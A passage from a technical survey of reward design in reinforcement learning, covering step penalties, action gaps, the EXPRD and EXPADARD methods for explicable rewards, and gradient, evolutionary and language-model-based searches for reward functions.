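The evidence on action gaps in deep learning is mixed. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports that gaps are often very small there and that increasing them is generally beneficial. It divides the gap by the average size of the action values to compare learners whose values are on different scales. On the 60-state chain, dividing the gaps by the average size of the state values gives about 0.8% for the goal reward and about 0.4% for the step penalty, so this measure would favor the goal reward, which is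 slower to learn from. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a disagreement about whether larger gaps are always desirable. When gaps are small, training keeps changing which action looks best, and Schaul and colleagues found that this helps the agent explore.

The size of the gap may also matter less than how much it varies. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) concludes that agents with low discount factors perform poorly mainly because gap size differs between states, not because the gaps are small. On the chain, the gap beside the goal is about 38 times the gap at the far end, under both the goal reward and the step penalty. An estimation error too small to matter near the goal can therefore reverse the agent's choice at the start.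 Van Seijen and colleagues made the gaps more even without changing the reward, by having the learner store its estimates on a logarithmic scale.

The effect of a step penalty on exploration partly carries over to networks. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) argues that adding a constant to the reward amounts to changing a network's starting values, as it does in a table. A positive constant makes the learner stick to actions it knows, which is useful when it must learn from a fixed set of recorded data. But a network doesn't have a separate entry for each action in each state, as a table does. When it learns that one action is poor, its estimates for similar actions it has never tried may fall too, so the proofs for tables no longer apply.

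In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a step penalty with a dense reward on a simulated two-joint arm that has to reach a target. They trained the agents with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used deep learning method for continuous movements. The dense reward penalised the arm's distance from the target and added 1 for each step the arm was inside the target. Agents learned faster with the dense reward, the opposite of what happened to the Q-learner with badly designed subgoals. But by the end of training, agents given the step penalty reached the target about three times as fast as those given the dense reward in the easy version of the task, and about twice as fast in the hard one. In the hard version, they also scored higher on the dense reward than the agents trained on it.

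Besides the reward, the two setups differed in when a run ended. Runs with the step penalty ended only when the arm reached the target and almost stopped, while runs with the dense reward always lasted 1,000 steps. This may partly explain why the agents trained with the step penalty also stayed on the target longer.

The step penalty worked only if the untrained agent sometimes reached the target by accident. If it never does, all its runs look equally bad. The same problem arises with language models when every answer to a prompt gets nearly the same reward. Vasan and colleagues found that how often the agent reached the target early in training predicted how well it would learn, and that the designer could increase this number by changing how long the agent tries before a reset. Their rule of thumb was at least ten hits in the first 20,000 steps. With time limits chosen this way and a reward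 of −1 per step, four real robots learned to reach their goals from camera images in two to three hours.

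## How can a teacher write rewards that are quick to learn from and easy to read?

Shaping with the optimal value function as the potential makes learning fast, but it assigns a reward to almost every action in every state, so a person reading the rewards would struggle to work out the task. A single reward at the goal is easy to read but slow to learn from. Rewarding hand-picked subgoals can lead the learner to keep revisiting them instead of reaching the goal.

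In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues looked for a reward without these faults. Their method, EXPRD, uses a teacher that knows the task, its objective reward and its best policies. The teacher designs an *explicable reward*, which speeds up learning but covers few enough states for a person to read it.

### Who needs to read a reward

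Some learners are people, and Devidze mentions educational games, virtual-reality training simulators and programming exercises in which pupils snap blocks together. A pupil can use a hint such as "picking up the key is worth points", but not a table with hundreds of entries. An instructor who understands the rewards can also see where a pupil is going wrong.

Engineers also have reasons to want a short list of rewards. They often describe a robot's task as a series of subgoals or logical rules, which already limits where rewards can go. If the robot misbehaves, they have to find the reward that caused it, which is easier in a short list. A short list also makes it easier to notice if someone has tampered with the rewards to make the agent learn something else.

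Devidze and colleagues measure sparseness by counting the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. This is only a proxy for readability. With four actions, a reward that covers six states can still contain 24 numbers. A person might also find a regular pattern over many states easier to follow than a few unrelated values. These experiments used only programs as learners.

### A weaker form of invariance

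Potential-based shaping keeps exactly the same set of best policies. EXPRD is meant to guarantee only that any policy that is best under the designed reward is also best under the objective reward, so some of the original best policies may no longer be best under the designed one. On the five-by-five floor, for example, there are 70 shortest routes from one corner to the other. A teacher could make the route along the wall the only best one, and the designer would lose nothing because that route is as short as the other 69.

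To enforce this, the teacher picks a target policy π from the best policies. Let Q(s, a) be the expected designed return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The designed reward must satisfy

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ*(s)

for every state s and every action a that is not among the best there under the objective reward. The margin δ*(s) is the smallest loss that any such action causes in s, measured by the objective reward. These inequalities resemble those of Sowerby and colleagues, who made the margin as large as possible. Here the task itself fixes the margin.

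Devidze and colleagues say that these conditions guarantee the weaker invariance. This is true if the conditions hold for every best policy, or if every state has only one best action. But to save computation, the teacher may impose them for a single target policy, and then the guarantee can fail where two actions are equally good. The conditions don't limit the reward for the action that the target policy doesn't use, so a large reward there could draw the learner back to that state repeatedly. In the main experiment, a direct check of the finished designs showed no such failure. The later, adaptive version of the method prevents this by applying its inequality to every action.

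### Scoring a reward at several horizons

To compare rewards that meet the conditions, the teacher needs a measure of how fast a learner will learn from them. Devidze and colleagues base theirs on the *h-step optimality gap*:

δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

Q_h(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and then following the target policy for h more steps. With h = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

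In the earlier corridor of three states, with a goal worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back into the wall from the first state lowers the learner's long-run return by 0.081. Under the goal reward, the gap is zero at h = 0 and h = 1 because neither choice has led to the goal yet. At h = 2, only the direct route has reached the goal, so the gap rises to 0.81. From h = 3 onwards, both routes have reached it and the gap is 0.081. A learner that considers only its next two rewards therefore can't distinguish the right action from the wrong one.

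When the potential is the optimal value function, the gap is 0.081 at every horizon, because the step back immediately loses 0.081 and every later step under the target policy earns zero. Devidze and colleagues prove in general that, under this ideal shaping, every short-term gap equals the long-run gap under the objective reward.

Their measure of informativeness adds up how far a reward falls short of this ideal:

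I(R) = − Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

The sums run over a chosen set of horizons, all the states and all the wrong actions. δ*(s, a) is the long-run gap for action a in state s under the objective reward. The max(0, …) is a *hinge loss*, which penalizes a gap that is too small but gives no credit for one that is larger than necessary. The highest possible score is therefore 0, and ideal shaping reaches it.

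In the corridor, the goal reward falls short by 0.081 in the first state and 0.171 in the middle one at horizon 0, and by 0.081 in the first state at horizon 1. Its score over the two horizons is therefore −0.333. Ideal shaping removes these shortfalls, but it needs a penalty in every state.

### Choosing which states to reward

Once the teacher has decided which states may carry rewards, finding the best values for them is a routine calculation. Each Q_h is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the learner would visit each state. The gaps are weighted sums too, and the negative hinge loss of a weighted sum is *concave*, so a search can't get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. The invariance conditions are linear, and the objective reward satisfies them, so at least one solution always exists.

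In the corridor, let the teacher reward one state besides the last one, which already has the goal reward. If the teacher picks the first state, the middle state still gives no immediate feedback, and the score can't rise above −0.171. If the teacher picks the middle state, the best score is −0.081. The following reward achieves it:

| State | Step towards the goal | Step back |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
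| Middle | 0.09 | −0.081 |
| Last | 1 | −0.081 |

The 0.09 also helps in the first state. There it arrives one step later and is worth 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, exactly the gap that was missing under the goal reward at horizon 1. The last state needs a penalty because a learner could otherwise step back and collect the 0.09 again. Going on to the goal would still be better, but only by 0.109 instead of the required 0.19.

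Choosing the states is harder, because a world with 48 candidates has about 1.7 million possible sets of five. EXPRD uses a greedy search, which tries each state in turn, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until it reaches a limit of B states. Picking five states out of 48 this way means solving 230 concave problems. The teacher can also give extra credit, weighted by λ, to states that seem important, such as doorways. At λ = 0 the search uses only informativeness, and when λ is very large the choice depends on the teacher's list.

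Greedy searches can miss good combinations, so Devidze and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. It applies to a slightly different score, with a penalty on the squared size of the rewards, and compares gains over the best reward that uses only the goal states:

gain of greedy choice ≥ (1 − e^(−ρ)) × gain of best choice

ρ = κ · (m / M) · d²_min / (d²_max + d²_min)

The constants m and M are lower and upper limits on how sharply the score curves when a few rewards change. At the best reward for the chosen states, d_max is an upper limit on the slope of the score with respect to the rewards already in use, and d_min is the least slope at any unused state. The constant κ, which is at most 1, describes how far the rewards in a new state can change before they break the invariance conditions.

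The greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain if ρ is 1, and at least about 10% if ρ is 0.1. This guarantee falls to zero if there is any unused state where a small reward would make no difference. The proof also assumes that the score is smooth, but the hinge loss has a corner where its slope jumps. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the hinge loss, and experiments are needed to show how well the greedy search works with it.

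### Four rooms

The main test, ROOM, is a seven-by-seven grid divided into four rooms, with the goal in the top right corner. The objective reward is 10 for stepping right from the goal cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. One action in ten goes wrong, and stepping into the outer wall at the bottom left corner ends the episode with no reward. The discount factor is 0.95. The agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and picks a random action one time in ten. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps.

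The appendix of Devidze's thesis gives the number of training episodes before the learner earned a given share of the full objective reward, based on averages over 40 runs. (The informativeness scores are averages, in a slightly different form from the sum above, and 0 is still the best possible.)

| Designed reward | States with a reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
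| Goal reward only | 1 | −0.156 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | never | never |
| EXPRD with the same subgoals | 6 | −0.107 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, 3 states of its own choice | 4 | −0.084 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, 5 states of its own choice | 6 | −0.071 | 280 | 822 |
| EXPRD, no limit on states | 49 | 0 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping with the best value function | 49 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

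The hand-made reward covered five states besides the goal: the four doorways between rooms and the centre of one room. In each, the learner got 1 for a best action and −1 for any other. With this reward, the learner settled on bad behaviour. A likely reason is that it could walk through a doorway, step back and walk through again. Without slips, collecting 1 on every second step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, while the goal is worth 10 and ends the run. Devidze's check confirms that the reward was wrong, since in at least one state the action this reward favoured was worth 4.8 less than the best action, measured by the objective reward.

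EXPRD repaired this reward by choosing new values for the same subgoal states, subject to the invariance conditions. The learner then reached 75% of the full reward after 773 episodes, but it needed 14,252 to reach 95%, only about 30% fewer than with the goal reward alone. When the greedy search also chose the states, the learner reached 95% after 1,514 episodes with three states and after 822 with five. The search selected doorways, although it was given no information that they mattered.

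Devidze also repaired the faulty hand-made reward in another way, by solving the task under it and using the resulting value function as a potential. By the shaping theorem, this preserves the best policies. The learner reached 95% in 146 episodes, faster than with any of the sparse designs, but the reward again covered all 49 states.

The informativeness score is a useful but inexact guide to these results. The repaired potential scored −0.080, slightly worse than EXPRD's choice of five states, but with the repaired potential the learner needed less than a fifth as many episodes. The last two rewards in the table both have a perfect score, but the learner took six times as long with one as with the other. The hand-made reward scored better than the goal reward even though it taught the wrong behaviour, so the score is meaningful only for rewards that satisfy the invariance conditions.

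In this task, the more readable reward took longer to learn from. When the teacher cut the rewarded states from 49 to six, training took 822 episodes, up from 15 under ideal shaping. That was still about 25 times faster than training with the goal reward alone.

### A key and a goal

ROOM is small enough for the teacher to consider each cell separately. In the second test, LINEK, the learner moves along a line from 0 to 1. It must pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2, carry it to the goal region between 0.9 and 1, and then step right. Each move covers about 0.075, so getting from the key to the goal takes about ten moves. The objective reward gives nothing for picking up the key.

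A position on a line can take infinitely many values, so the teacher works with a simplified task. It divides the line into 20 segments and counts each one twice, with and without the key, which gives 40 states. EXPRD designs a reward for these states, and every position in a segment gets that segment's reward. The Q-learner divides the line more finely.

The learner made no progress with the objective reward. It learned much faster with shaping, with an EXPRD reward that covered all the segments, and with a sparse EXPRD reward that covered only five states besides the goal states. The sparse reward was high for picking up the key, which a person would probably have chosen too.

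Devidze proves a limit on what the learner can lose because the teacher planned with the simplified task. If a further condition on the simplification holds, the loss is at most

2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)³)

where ε_R is the largest difference in reward between two positions in the same segment, ε_T measures the largest difference in where an action leads from them, and R_max is the largest reward. In LINEK, with γ = 0.95 and R_max = 10, this comes to 800 ε_R + 38,000 ε_T. No policy can earn more than 10 there, so the bound is informative only if positions in the same segment behave almost identically. They don't, because the same move from opposite ends of a segment usually leads to different segments. The good result in LINEK is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

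### Rewards that change as the learner improves

EXPRD designs a reward once, without accounting for what the learner can already do. If a learner can already get through three rooms but always turns the wrong way in the fourth, most of the rewards no longer help it learn. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) presents a version called EXPADARD, in which the teacher observes the learner's current policy and redesigns the reward in rounds.

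Ideally, the teacher would choose the reward that leads to the best policy after the learner's next update. This is a two-level problem:

choose R to maximise J(π_new), where π_new = L(π_L, R)

L is the learning algorithm and π_L is the learner's current policy. J scores a policy by the average advantage of its actions in the states that the target policy visits. The advantage A(s, a) compares an action with the target policy's own action under the objective reward.

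Solving this directly is expensive, because the teacher would have to run the learner's update for every candidate reward, and it would need to know the algorithm. Devidze and colleagues therefore worked out the answer for a simple learner. This learner keeps a table of preferences, turns them into probabilities, and takes one small policy-gradient step at a time. If it looks only at its next reward, the teacher should maximise

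I₁(R) = Σ_s d_T(s) d_L(s) Σ_a p(a|s)² [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. Ā(s) and R̄(s) are the average advantage and average designed reward in that state, weighted by these probabilities.

The first bracket is positive if an action is better than what the learner does on average in that state, and the second is positive if the action has a higher designed reward than average. Their product raises the score when the designed reward favours the better actions and lowers it when the reward favours the worse ones.

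The other factors determine where feedback is most useful. The target policy and the learner spend shares d_T(s) and d_L(s) of their time in state s. A state that the learner never visits adds nothing to the score, because the learner would never receive the reward there. A state that the target policy never visits adds nothing either, because J doesn't count it.

The probability of an action appears squared because it affects both the size of the learner's step for that action and how much the step changes the learner's behaviour. An action that the learner has stopped taking therefore has no weight of its own.

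The teacher needs to know the learner's policy to compute this score, but not its learning algorithm. Devidze and colleagues therefore also use the formula for learners other than the simple kind they derived it for.

### Three actions by hand

Devidze and colleagues prove that the one-step criterion works quickly for a very short-sighted learner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and breaks ties at random. The teacher may set each reward between −R_max and R_max.

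For example, a state might have three actions with advantages 0, −1 and −4, which the learner at first chooses equally often. When all the actions in use are equally likely, raising the reward for a better-than-average action increases the score, and raising it for a worse-than-average action decreases the score. The teacher therefore gives R_max to the better-than-average actions and −R_max to the worse-than-average ones.

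| | Best action | Second action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Round 1: difference from the average of −1.67 | +1.67 | +0.67 | −2.33 |
| Round 1: reward | R_max | R_max | −R_max |
| Learner's new probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Round 2: difference from the average of −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | not in use |
| Round 2: reward | R_max | −R_max | −R_max |
| Learner's new probabilities | 1 | 0 | 0 |

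The teacher doesn't penalize the second action in the first round because the worst action lowers the average. Once the worst action is gone, the average rises and the second action falls below it. Each round eliminates at least one action, so the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. The number of states doesn't affect the number of rounds, since the teacher corrects all states in parallel. A round can still take a long time, because the learner has to learn the new rewards in every state before the next round begins.

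The proof relies on keeping the old penalty for the worst action in the second round. The learner no longer takes that action, so its reward doesn't affect the score. But the general rule stated earlier in the proof would set this reward to R_max. The learner would then return to the worst action in the next round, drop the second one, and switch between the two forever. To avoid this, the teacher has to leave old penalties in place whenever the score doesn't depend on them.

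The rewards in the intermediate rounds don't have to satisfy invariance either. In the first round, the second action earns as much as the best one, so a learner that stopped there would keep choosing the second action half the time. The theorem requires only that the rewards stay within their bounds.

The proof shows that a teacher who follows the one-step criterion gets to the right policy in this simple case. It doesn't show that the short-sighted learner benefits from a changing reward. Within the same bounds, the teacher could give R_max to the best action and −R_max to the others from the start, and the learner would need only one round. Testing whether adapting the reward helps requires experiments in which the teacher can't reward each action separately.

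### Learners with different habits

Devidze and colleagues ran such experiments in new versions of ROOM and LINEK. This time, to make the reward readable, every state in a group had to have the same reward for a given action. In ROOM, they grouped the cells into ten blocks, which left 40 numbers to choose. In LINEK, a small decision tree sorted the states into five groups by features such as whether the agent had the key. Unlike in the theorem, the teacher also had to satisfy the invariance conditions.

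The learner used a tabular version of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In one setting, it began by choosing all actions with equal probability. In the other, Devidze and colleagues used five learners that were initially prone to different mistakes. These learners started with a 50% chance of taking a wrong action at various doorways in ROOM and a 70% chance in various states in LINEK.

The experiments compared four rewards: the objective reward, a reward that satisfied the constraints but wasn't designed to be informative, the fixed EXPRD reward, and the adaptive one. Learners improved fastest with the adaptive reward in both tasks, averaged over 40 runs in ROOM and 30 in LINEK. In ROOM, its advantage was larger for the group with varied starting policies, as one would expect if a fixed reward can't suit all of them. But the learners differed only in those policies. They all used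 the same algorithm, so the experiments don't test whether the criterion suits a Q-learner or a neural network as well.

A changing reward can also disrupt learning, because what the learner worked out under the old reward may be wrong under the new one. Devidze and colleagues therefore updated the learner's policy every two episodes but the reward only every five. When they changed the reward only every 100 episodes, the results varied less between runs and were just as good overall, so the teacher may not need to adapt very often. They leave a full analysis of stability to future work. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and still considers the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability unresolved.

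The reward that only satisfied the constraints comes from research on *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker alters an agent's rewards so that it learns a policy the attacker has chosen. Ma and colleagues (2019) and Rakhsha and colleagues (2020, 2021) treat this as an optimisation problem much like the teacher's, in which the chosen policy must be optimal under the new reward. But the attacker looks for the smallest change to the original reward that meets this condition, whereas the teacher looks for the reward that is quickest to learn from. Devidze points out that how fast agents learn the chosen policy from a poisoned reward is still an open question.

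### When is it worth teaching what the teacher already knows?

The main limit of both methods is that the teacher must already know a good policy and how much worse the other actions are. EXPRD also needs the probability of every move. In ROOM, a designer who knew all this could copy the policy into the learner's table and skip the training. The table's count of 822 episodes excludes the work of solving the task first.

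Teaching makes more sense when the teacher can't copy its knowledge into the learner. The clearest case is a human pupil, who has to practise no matter how well the instructor knows the answer. Devidze suggests comparing readable rewards with ordinary ones in surgical simulators. Until someone runs such a study, the idea that a sparse reward helps people learn faster remains a hypothesis.

The teacher may also have solved only a simplified version of the task. In LINEK, the teacher planned with 40 states, and the learner then worked out its behaviour on a finer scale. The learner could have started from a fixed policy for the 40 states, but it would still have had to refine that policy, and a reward gives it a target for doing so.

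The teacher's policy also doesn't have to be the best one. In the theorem for the short-sighted learner, the learner ends up choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state, judged by the target policy's long-run values. If the target policy is mediocre, the learner's choice can be better than the teacher's. Devidze and colleagues also note that the conditions in EXPRD can use approximate action values, though the guarantee of invariance is then only as good as the approximation.

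A teacher with many pupils has another reason to design rewards, because it has to solve the task only once and can then adapt the feedback to each pupil. Neither method can start unless someone knows a good policy. For tasks where nobody does, Devidze's thesis includes a third method, EXPLORS, in which the learner designs its own rewards while it learns.

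## How are good rewards found when nobody knows the best behaviour?

A teacher works out its rewards from a policy it already has. For most tasks nobody has such a policy, but the designer can still score the result of a run, for instance by counting worms eaten or games won. These scores are enough to search for a reward by trial and error. The designer picks a reward, lets the learner train on it, measures the objective return, and adjusts the reward before the next attempt. This search is an outer loop around the inner loop of learning.

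Exhaustive search, which tries every candidate on a list, works when a reward consists of three or four numbers. A neural network that computes a reward may contain many thousands of numbers, so the designer needs a way to tell which ones to change and in which direction.

### The effect of a reward after one update

Suppose that a policy-gradient learner has parameters w, which set the probabilities of its actions, and that the designed reward has parameters η. The learner takes one step:

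w′ = w + α g(w, η)

Here g is the direction in which the designed return rises fastest, and α is the step size. The designer cares about J(w′), the objective return of the updated policy. The reward parameters don't appear in J and can change it only by changing w′, so the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = dJ/dw′ × dw′/dη = dJ/dw′ × α ∂g/∂η

The first factor is how much the objective return would change if the policy shifted slightly. The second is how much a small change in the reward would have shifted the policy. The outer loop then adjusts η slightly in the direction that raises J.

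In one example, a learner chooses once between two actions, A and B. The objective reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the designed reward is η for A and 0 for B. The learner has one parameter, w, and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so J = p. The search starts from η = −1, which penalises the better action. The learner starts at w = 0, so p = 0.5, and α = 2.

The designed return is pη, and its slope with respect to w is p(1 − p)η, here −0.25. The learner therefore moves w to −0.5, and p falls to 0.378. The two factors are

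dJ/dw′ = 0.378 × 0.622 = 0.235

dw′/dη = α p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

and their product is about 0.118. A direct check agrees: with η = −0.9 the learner would have ended at p = 0.389, a gain of about 0.012 for a change of 0.1 in η. If the outer loop uses a step size of 10, it raises η from −1 to about 0.18. The reward now favours A, and the learner's next update takes p from 0.378 up to 0.397.

In a real task, the designer can compute the second factor directly from the learner's update rule but has to estimate the first from runs. The usual estimate weights each action by the objective return that followed it. If no run has earned any objective reward, the estimate is zero and η doesn't change. A gradient search therefore needs at least an occasional success to make progress.

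### Evolved programs and tuned planners

Evolutionary search can go beyond a fixed list and needs no derivatives. Ackley and Littman used it in 1991 to produce rewards for their artificial creatures. Genetic programming, one method of this kind, keeps a population of small programs, scores each one, and makes the next generation by altering and recombining the best. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to reward functions in the Hungry-Thirsty world. Each program computed a reward from state variables. Its score was the fitness of animals that learned from that reward in worlds that differed in which corners held food and water.

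When the programs could read only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward beat the one Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search, because evolution wasn't confined to a grid of values. When they could also read the animal's position, the search lagged for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward. When Niekum added two or four meaningless variables (random whole numbers from 0 to 4), progress slowed only a little. This is encouraging for larger problems, though the test world has just 36 cells.

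Niekum wanted a new problem that is easier to solve than the original and has a closely related solution. Shaping with a potential-based reward instead leaves the original problem in place, and the learner eventually "learns away" the reward's effect. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggest that searching for a reward function might be particularly useful when the agent may face any of a range of environments, when the environment changes, or when the agent's life is short.

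Evolutionary search uses only each reward's overall score. Sorg, Singh and Lewis used more information in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. They noticed that a planner with a fixed model turns each reward into a specific policy, so the numbers in the reward are in effect parameters of that policy. Sorg later used their method, PGRD, in Marble Maze and Othello.

The planner looks d steps ahead, computes a value for each action and picks high-valued actions more often. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of an action's value with respect to one weight is the discounted total of that feature the agent expects to collect under its plan, which it can compute while planning. After each step, the agent raises the weights that made its recent actions more likely, in proportion to the objective reward it has just received. At depth 0 the agent does no planning, and PGRD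 becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method.

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in a version of the three-corridor foraging world where looking six steps ahead is enough. Agents that looked fewer than six steps ahead improved their reward and ate more within a single life of 5,000 steps, while those that looked six steps ahead had nothing to gain. Agents at every depth approached the best possible behaviour when the reward had a separate value for every pair of observation and action. When the reward instead used a few features for how recently the agent had visited each place, agents that looked three to five steps ahead approached the best behaviour sooner, but those that looked less far ahead never reached it.

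A flexible enough reward could make up for a wrong model. Sorg and colleagues gave some agents a map with no walls between the corridors. These agents still reached the best behaviour, but took more than ten times as long. The agent that ignored the map learned fastest.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

PGRD changes only the reward and leaves the planner fixed. If the agent is also learning its policy, the effect of a reward depends on when the agent receives it. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, handled this by tracing the reward's effect through one policy update, as in the two-action example. Their method, LIRPG, trains two neural network modules together. It trains the policy on the objective reward plus a small multiple of a learned reward, and trains the learned reward on the objective reward alone. Measuring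 the updated policy properly would require a fresh run, so LIRPG instead reuses the old run and weights each action by how much more or less likely the update has made it.

In all 15 Atari games, agents with LIRPG's learned reward beat agents trained on the game score alone, by more than ten percent in nine of them. In 13 of the games, they also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. The comparison favours LIRPG, however, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of its two extra settings for each game and plotted the best results, while the agents trained on the score alone kept their default settings.

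The second test of LIRPG was cleaner because it involved no tuning for each task. Five simulated robots had to learn to move, and they received the objective reward in a lump every 20 steps. LIRPG did better on four robots and worse on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. In a further test, the policy received only the learned reward. It did about as well on three robots as it had with both rewards, worse on one and better on one, so the learned reward contained most of the information about the task.

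LIRPG looks only one update ahead, so it can't credit exploration that helps many runs later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returns to the evolutionary setting, where only the reward passes from one life to the next. In its Empty Rooms test, the learner starts each life with a random policy and has 200 runs to find and exploit an invisible goal. The goal stays in one place during each life and moves between lives.

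A useful reward here would encourage the learner to enter new places until it found the goal, and afterwards to go straight back to it. A reward that depends only on the current cell can't do this, because no cell is good in every life. Zheng and colleagues therefore computed the reward with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps, and fed it the learner's whole history, including earlier runs. The outer loop maximises the objective return over the entire life. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so they apply the chain rule across only a fixed number of updates and use a second network to predict the return from the rest of the life.

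They report that rewards learned this way can encourage exploration across runs and anticipate changes in the task. They don't argue that a reward is always the best place to store knowledge. A policy copied from an earlier life affects behaviour immediately, while a reward takes longer because it works through learning. The advantage of a reward is that it records what to achieve and leaves the learner to find out how.

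### Exploration bonuses and a designer's hints

All the gradient methods above need some objective reward to start from. *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) presents EXPLORS, which adds exploration bonuses to the learned reward so that the learner keeps trying new things until it finds some objective reward. Devidze et al. report that this speeds up learning even when the objective reward is sparse.

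Devidze tested EXPLORS on a chain of states, on ROOM and on LINEK, each with and without distractor states. The chain tests used both a Q-learner and REINFORCE, and the other tests used only REINFORCE. Distractors are a sensible test of this design because the learned part of the reward might favour the first source of reward the learner finds, and the bonus might keep sending the learner to useless states.

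Often the designer has some idea of what good behaviour looks like but isn't sure that it is right. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer loop decide how far to trust such hints. Their method, BARFI, trains the learner on

R(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × objective reward + φ₃(s) × hint

and adjusts all three φ terms to raise the objective return. If a hint leads the learner astray in some state, the search can reduce its weight there to zero or make it negative.

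BARFI also differs from LIRPG in the derivative it uses. Once learning has settled at some w\*, the update direction g(w\*, φ) is zero. If φ changes slightly, w\* has to shift so that g stays zero:

(∂g/∂w) (dw\*/dφ) + ∂g/∂φ = 0, so dw\*/dφ = −(∂g/∂w)⁻¹ ∂g/∂φ

This gives the reward's effect on where learning ends up, without a record of the steps in between. It assumes that learning settles. Computing the inverse takes a lot of work for a large network, so BARFI approximates it. The outer loop also favours rewards that let the learner do well with a low discount factor, much as Sowerby and colleagues preferred a low subjective discount.

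Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding the hint to the objective reward and with a form of potential-based shaping. In Cart Pole, the good hints rewarded actions from an effective policy and the misleading ones rewarded actions from a very poor policy. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the good hints matched a known solution and the partly useful ones rewarded only speed.

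| How the learner uses the hints | Cart Pole, good hints | Cart Pole, misleading hints | Mountain Car, good hints | Mountain Car, partly useful hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them to the objective reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based form | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI slightly reduces performance when the hints are good and prevents severe failure when they are bad. The strange shaping results are consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because the theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state and these hints also depend on the action. A learner that follows good advice twice in a row receives γ times the hint minus the hint, which is slightly negative, so this version of shaping penalises correct behaviour.

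More importantly, they prove that genuine potential-based shaping doesn't change a policy-gradient learner's average update. It can also make individual updates noisier. Shaping changes the return from any step onwards by −Φ(s), whatever the learner does next, and a policy-gradient update averages out anything that doesn't depend on the action. To speed up such a learner on average, a designer therefore needs rewards that aren't potential-based.

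### Does the search pay for itself?

In Fish-or-Bait, finding the reward took far more steps than the reward saved. Bratman and colleagues introduced two terms to separate the benefit of a reward from the effort of finding it. A reward gives *weak mitigation* if the learner does better with it than with the objective reward, regardless of how the designer found it. *Strong mitigation* also requires the search to use part of the learner's own computing budget, as it did when they compared agents with equal computing time per decision.

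Their agents consist of an actor, which plans, and a critic, which chooses the actor's reward. The critic can treat choosing among 125 candidate rewards like choosing among slot machines. But a reward may take a while to show its effect, and trying one reward can leave the actor in a bad position for the next. The critic therefore has to keep each reward for a period before judging it.

Besides the small foraging world and Othello, Bratman and colleagues tested a larger foraging world with pits. With a correct model, agents that searched for good reward functions did better than those that didn't when they had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agents had to learn the model, those that searched did better at every budget tested, partly because their rewards led them to explore, which improved the model. These budgets exclude the work of choosing the critic's own settings.

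By the same standard, LIRPG's results on the simulated robots account for most of its search, because it learned the reward and the policy during the same million steps. The second module needed extra computation but no extra experience. When rewards are learned across lifetimes, however, the earlier lives aren't counted against the final learner, and the ordinary agents carry nothing over from one life to the next. That comparison therefore does little to account for the experience used to find the reward.

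### Language models that write reward code

Gradient methods need a reward made of adjustable numbers. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead has a language model write the reward as a short program. As Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, the language model reads a description of the task and proposes several reward programs. The system trains an agent on each one and keeps the best program. The language model then uses statistics on how each term of that reward behaved during training to write the next set.

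The programs run fast and people can read them. The language model also adds general knowledge to the search, such as that a robot must reach a box before pushing it, so the first candidates can give useful feedback before any agent has succeeded. But the outer loop takes a lot of compute. Eureka's original configuration trains 80 agents for one task, in 5 rounds of 16 candidates.

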